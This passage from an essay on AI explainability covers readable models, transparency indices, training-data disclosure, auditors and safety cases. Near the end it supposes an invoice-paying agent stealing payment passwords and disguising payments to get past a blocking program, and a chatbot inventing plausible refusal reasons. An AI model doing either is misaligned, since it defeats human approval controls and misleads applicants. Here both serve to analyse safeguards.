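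2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can also see at once which rule applied to him, correct a mistake in his record, or object that a court should not hold his age and sex against him.

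It is unsurprising that four rules could match COMPAS, which was not very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online, with no legal training, predicted arrests about as well from short descriptions of the defendants. When an outcome depends mostly on things that aren't in the file, a complicated model can do little better than a simple one. Rudin argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that at least one of them is probably simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

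The argument works best for data that already mean something to people, such as ages and missed payments, and less well for images, since a single pixel in a photograph of a mole means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that point to similar patches in earlier pictures. But a doctor shown two similar patches may still wonder whether the program responded to the colour, the edge or the lighting. Nobody has a readable substitute for AlphaFold2 or a large language model, either.

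People who put tested performance first, such as London and the computational reliabilists, can argue that a patient wants a correct diagnosis more than a readable one. Their position is strong when the test closely resembles the use, but weaker when it doesn't, as a well-known study of pneumonia shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One readable model had learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk, and a program that acted on this pattern would have sent them home. But their risk was lower only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

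Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because asthma patients did well in those records too. Someone found it by reading the rule. A neural network was the most accurate model in the study, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others they couldn't see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model that was about as accurate as the less readable ones they compared it with. Doctors could see the effect of asthma in the model and remove that effect.

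A readable model is sometimes less accurate than an opaque one, and the loss must then be weighed against what people can do with the reasons. Suppose an opaque model makes 1,500 mistakes about 10,000 loan applicants and a readable one makes 1,600. The readable model is better if clear reasons let applicants correct over 100 more mistakes than they could with the opaque one. This is quite possible when files contain wrong addresses and other people's debts. But appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because applicants don't appeal against loans they should not have been given. And a patient can't examine a photograph of her mole and point out where a diagnostic program went wrong, so the reasons would do little to make up for the lost accuracy.

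Rudin proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should also report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This modest requirement would settle many of these arguments with evidence. If a bank had to publish both figures, and its opaque model was only half a percentage point more accurate, it would find it hard to defend the secrecy.

### Disclosure without inspection

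No one can ask for a readable equivalent of a large general-purpose model, so campaigners have mostly asked developers to disclose information about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of information about their main models, including where the training data came from, how much energy training used, who uses the model and whether the company protects whistleblowers.

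The average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 points were new and the researchers had tightened others. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores don't line up with how far outsiders can look inside the models:

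| Company | Can outsiders download the model's weights? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | No | In the top three |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 26 |
| xAI | No | 14 |

A researcher can download DeepSeek's model, suppress parts of it and see what changes, although the company has disclosed little about how it made the model. Writer has disclosed a good deal about its practices, but researchers can't open its model. The two kinds of openness tend to go together. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies that release their weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't. But three of the five, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in the bottom half.

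None of the 100 points is about whether anyone can explain why a model gave a particular answer. The closest is whether users can see the text a model produces before its answer, and that text may not reflect how the model reached the answer. A company could score 100 for a model that its own engineers don't understand. It can earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. That is a fair way to measure candour, but it doesn't help someone who needs the information.

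Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that account, a researcher who finds an odd habit in a model can't check the training data for its source.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small teams have written adequate summaries, so the large companies can hardly claim that the task is too difficult.

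The most useful disclosure for judging a model's reliability may be how many test questions were in its training data. Suppose a model has seen 30 of the 100 questions in a test. If it gets all 30 right, along with 40 of the other 70, it scores 70 per cent overall but only 57 per cent on the questions that were new to it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately reported this overlap. Few companies published enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, either.

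Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardized data needed to track explainability over time do not exist. Without such data, nobody can say with much confidence whether AI systems in general are becoming easier to explain.

### Inspectors who act for the public

CK will probably never read a credit agency's code, and she might not understand it if she did. She can still benefit if a qualified inspector examines the system for her and reports honestly on it. This also avoids the problem of trade secrets, because the inspector can see confidential material without publishing it.

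The European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers of this kind over the systems it supervises. Officials can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. They can enter offices, copy records and question staff, and they can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income for each day it refuses.

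Inspectors need different things to check a trained model than to check ordinary software. They would learn little from the model's code about how it treats applicants from one district, and would do better with the training data, records of past decisions and permission to run their own cases. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation, training data and test data. They can ask for source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient, which seems the right order.

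In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 also deals with outside audits, and in September 2026 OpenAI made a proposal on safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. One for an AI agent that handles a company's invoices might claim that it can't pay anyone without a person's approval, and argue as follows:

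1. The agent doesn't have the passwords for the payment system. Outside testers spent two weeks trying to make it obtain them and failed.
2. If it did obtain them, a separate program would block the payment. This program blocked 290 of 300 attempts that the testers staged.
3. Nothing is likely to defeat both protections at once, in the engineers' judgement.

A reviewer can find the weak point without understanding the model. If the agent can steal a password and read the blocking program's rules, it may also be able to disguise the payment, and the third step fails. Anyone who can get the document can examine the argument for trusting the model, even though the model itself is still opaque. If interpretability improves, developers could add its findings as further evidence.

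A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the serious fire risk. The outside company engaged as independent adviser had signed off the work without examining it properly.

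Auditors should be able to choose their own tests, and the company they examine should not be able to replace them because it dislikes their findings. They must also publish enough for other experts to judge their work, even if the report leaves out trade secrets. Otherwise the public would just have to take the auditors' word instead of the company's.

### Which demand suits which use

People who are refused credit, benefits or parole need reasons above all, because they often know something that the decision-maker doesn't. These decisions also tend to rely on the kind of data that readable models handle well. It would be reasonable to let a company use an opaque model for such decisions only if it can show that the best readable one is substantially worse. Inspectors would still have to look for unfairness that no single applicant could detect.

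For a program that examines moles, evidence of reliability matters most. Hospitals should collect it from patients like their own, report it separately for different groups, and collect it again when they change cameras. Someone should also check for shortcuts, like relying on the snow behind the huskies, since the test data may share the training data's flaws. The doctors need test results before they rely on the sepsis algorithm, and the parents need some account of what it detected in their baby.

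A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for one set of tests to cover, and its explanations of its own answers are not yet dependable. Disclosure about its training and testing mainly helps the businesses and researchers who build on it. An ordinary user gains more from answers in a form she can check, such as a short program or a reference to a real paper.

An AI agent that can spend money or operate other people's computers may harm someone who never chose to use it. That person can't ask for reasons beforehand, and a record of past harm comes too late to protect them. For such agents, the strongest demand is that experts get access before release, along with a safety case they are free to challenge.

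One product may combine several of these uses. Suppose a bank scores applicants with one model and has a chatbot write the refusal letters. The chatbot can write a plausible letter that gives a missed payment as the reason, without any information about how the other model reached its score. The applicant might then spend her thirty-day appeal period disputing a payment that had nothing to do with the refusal.
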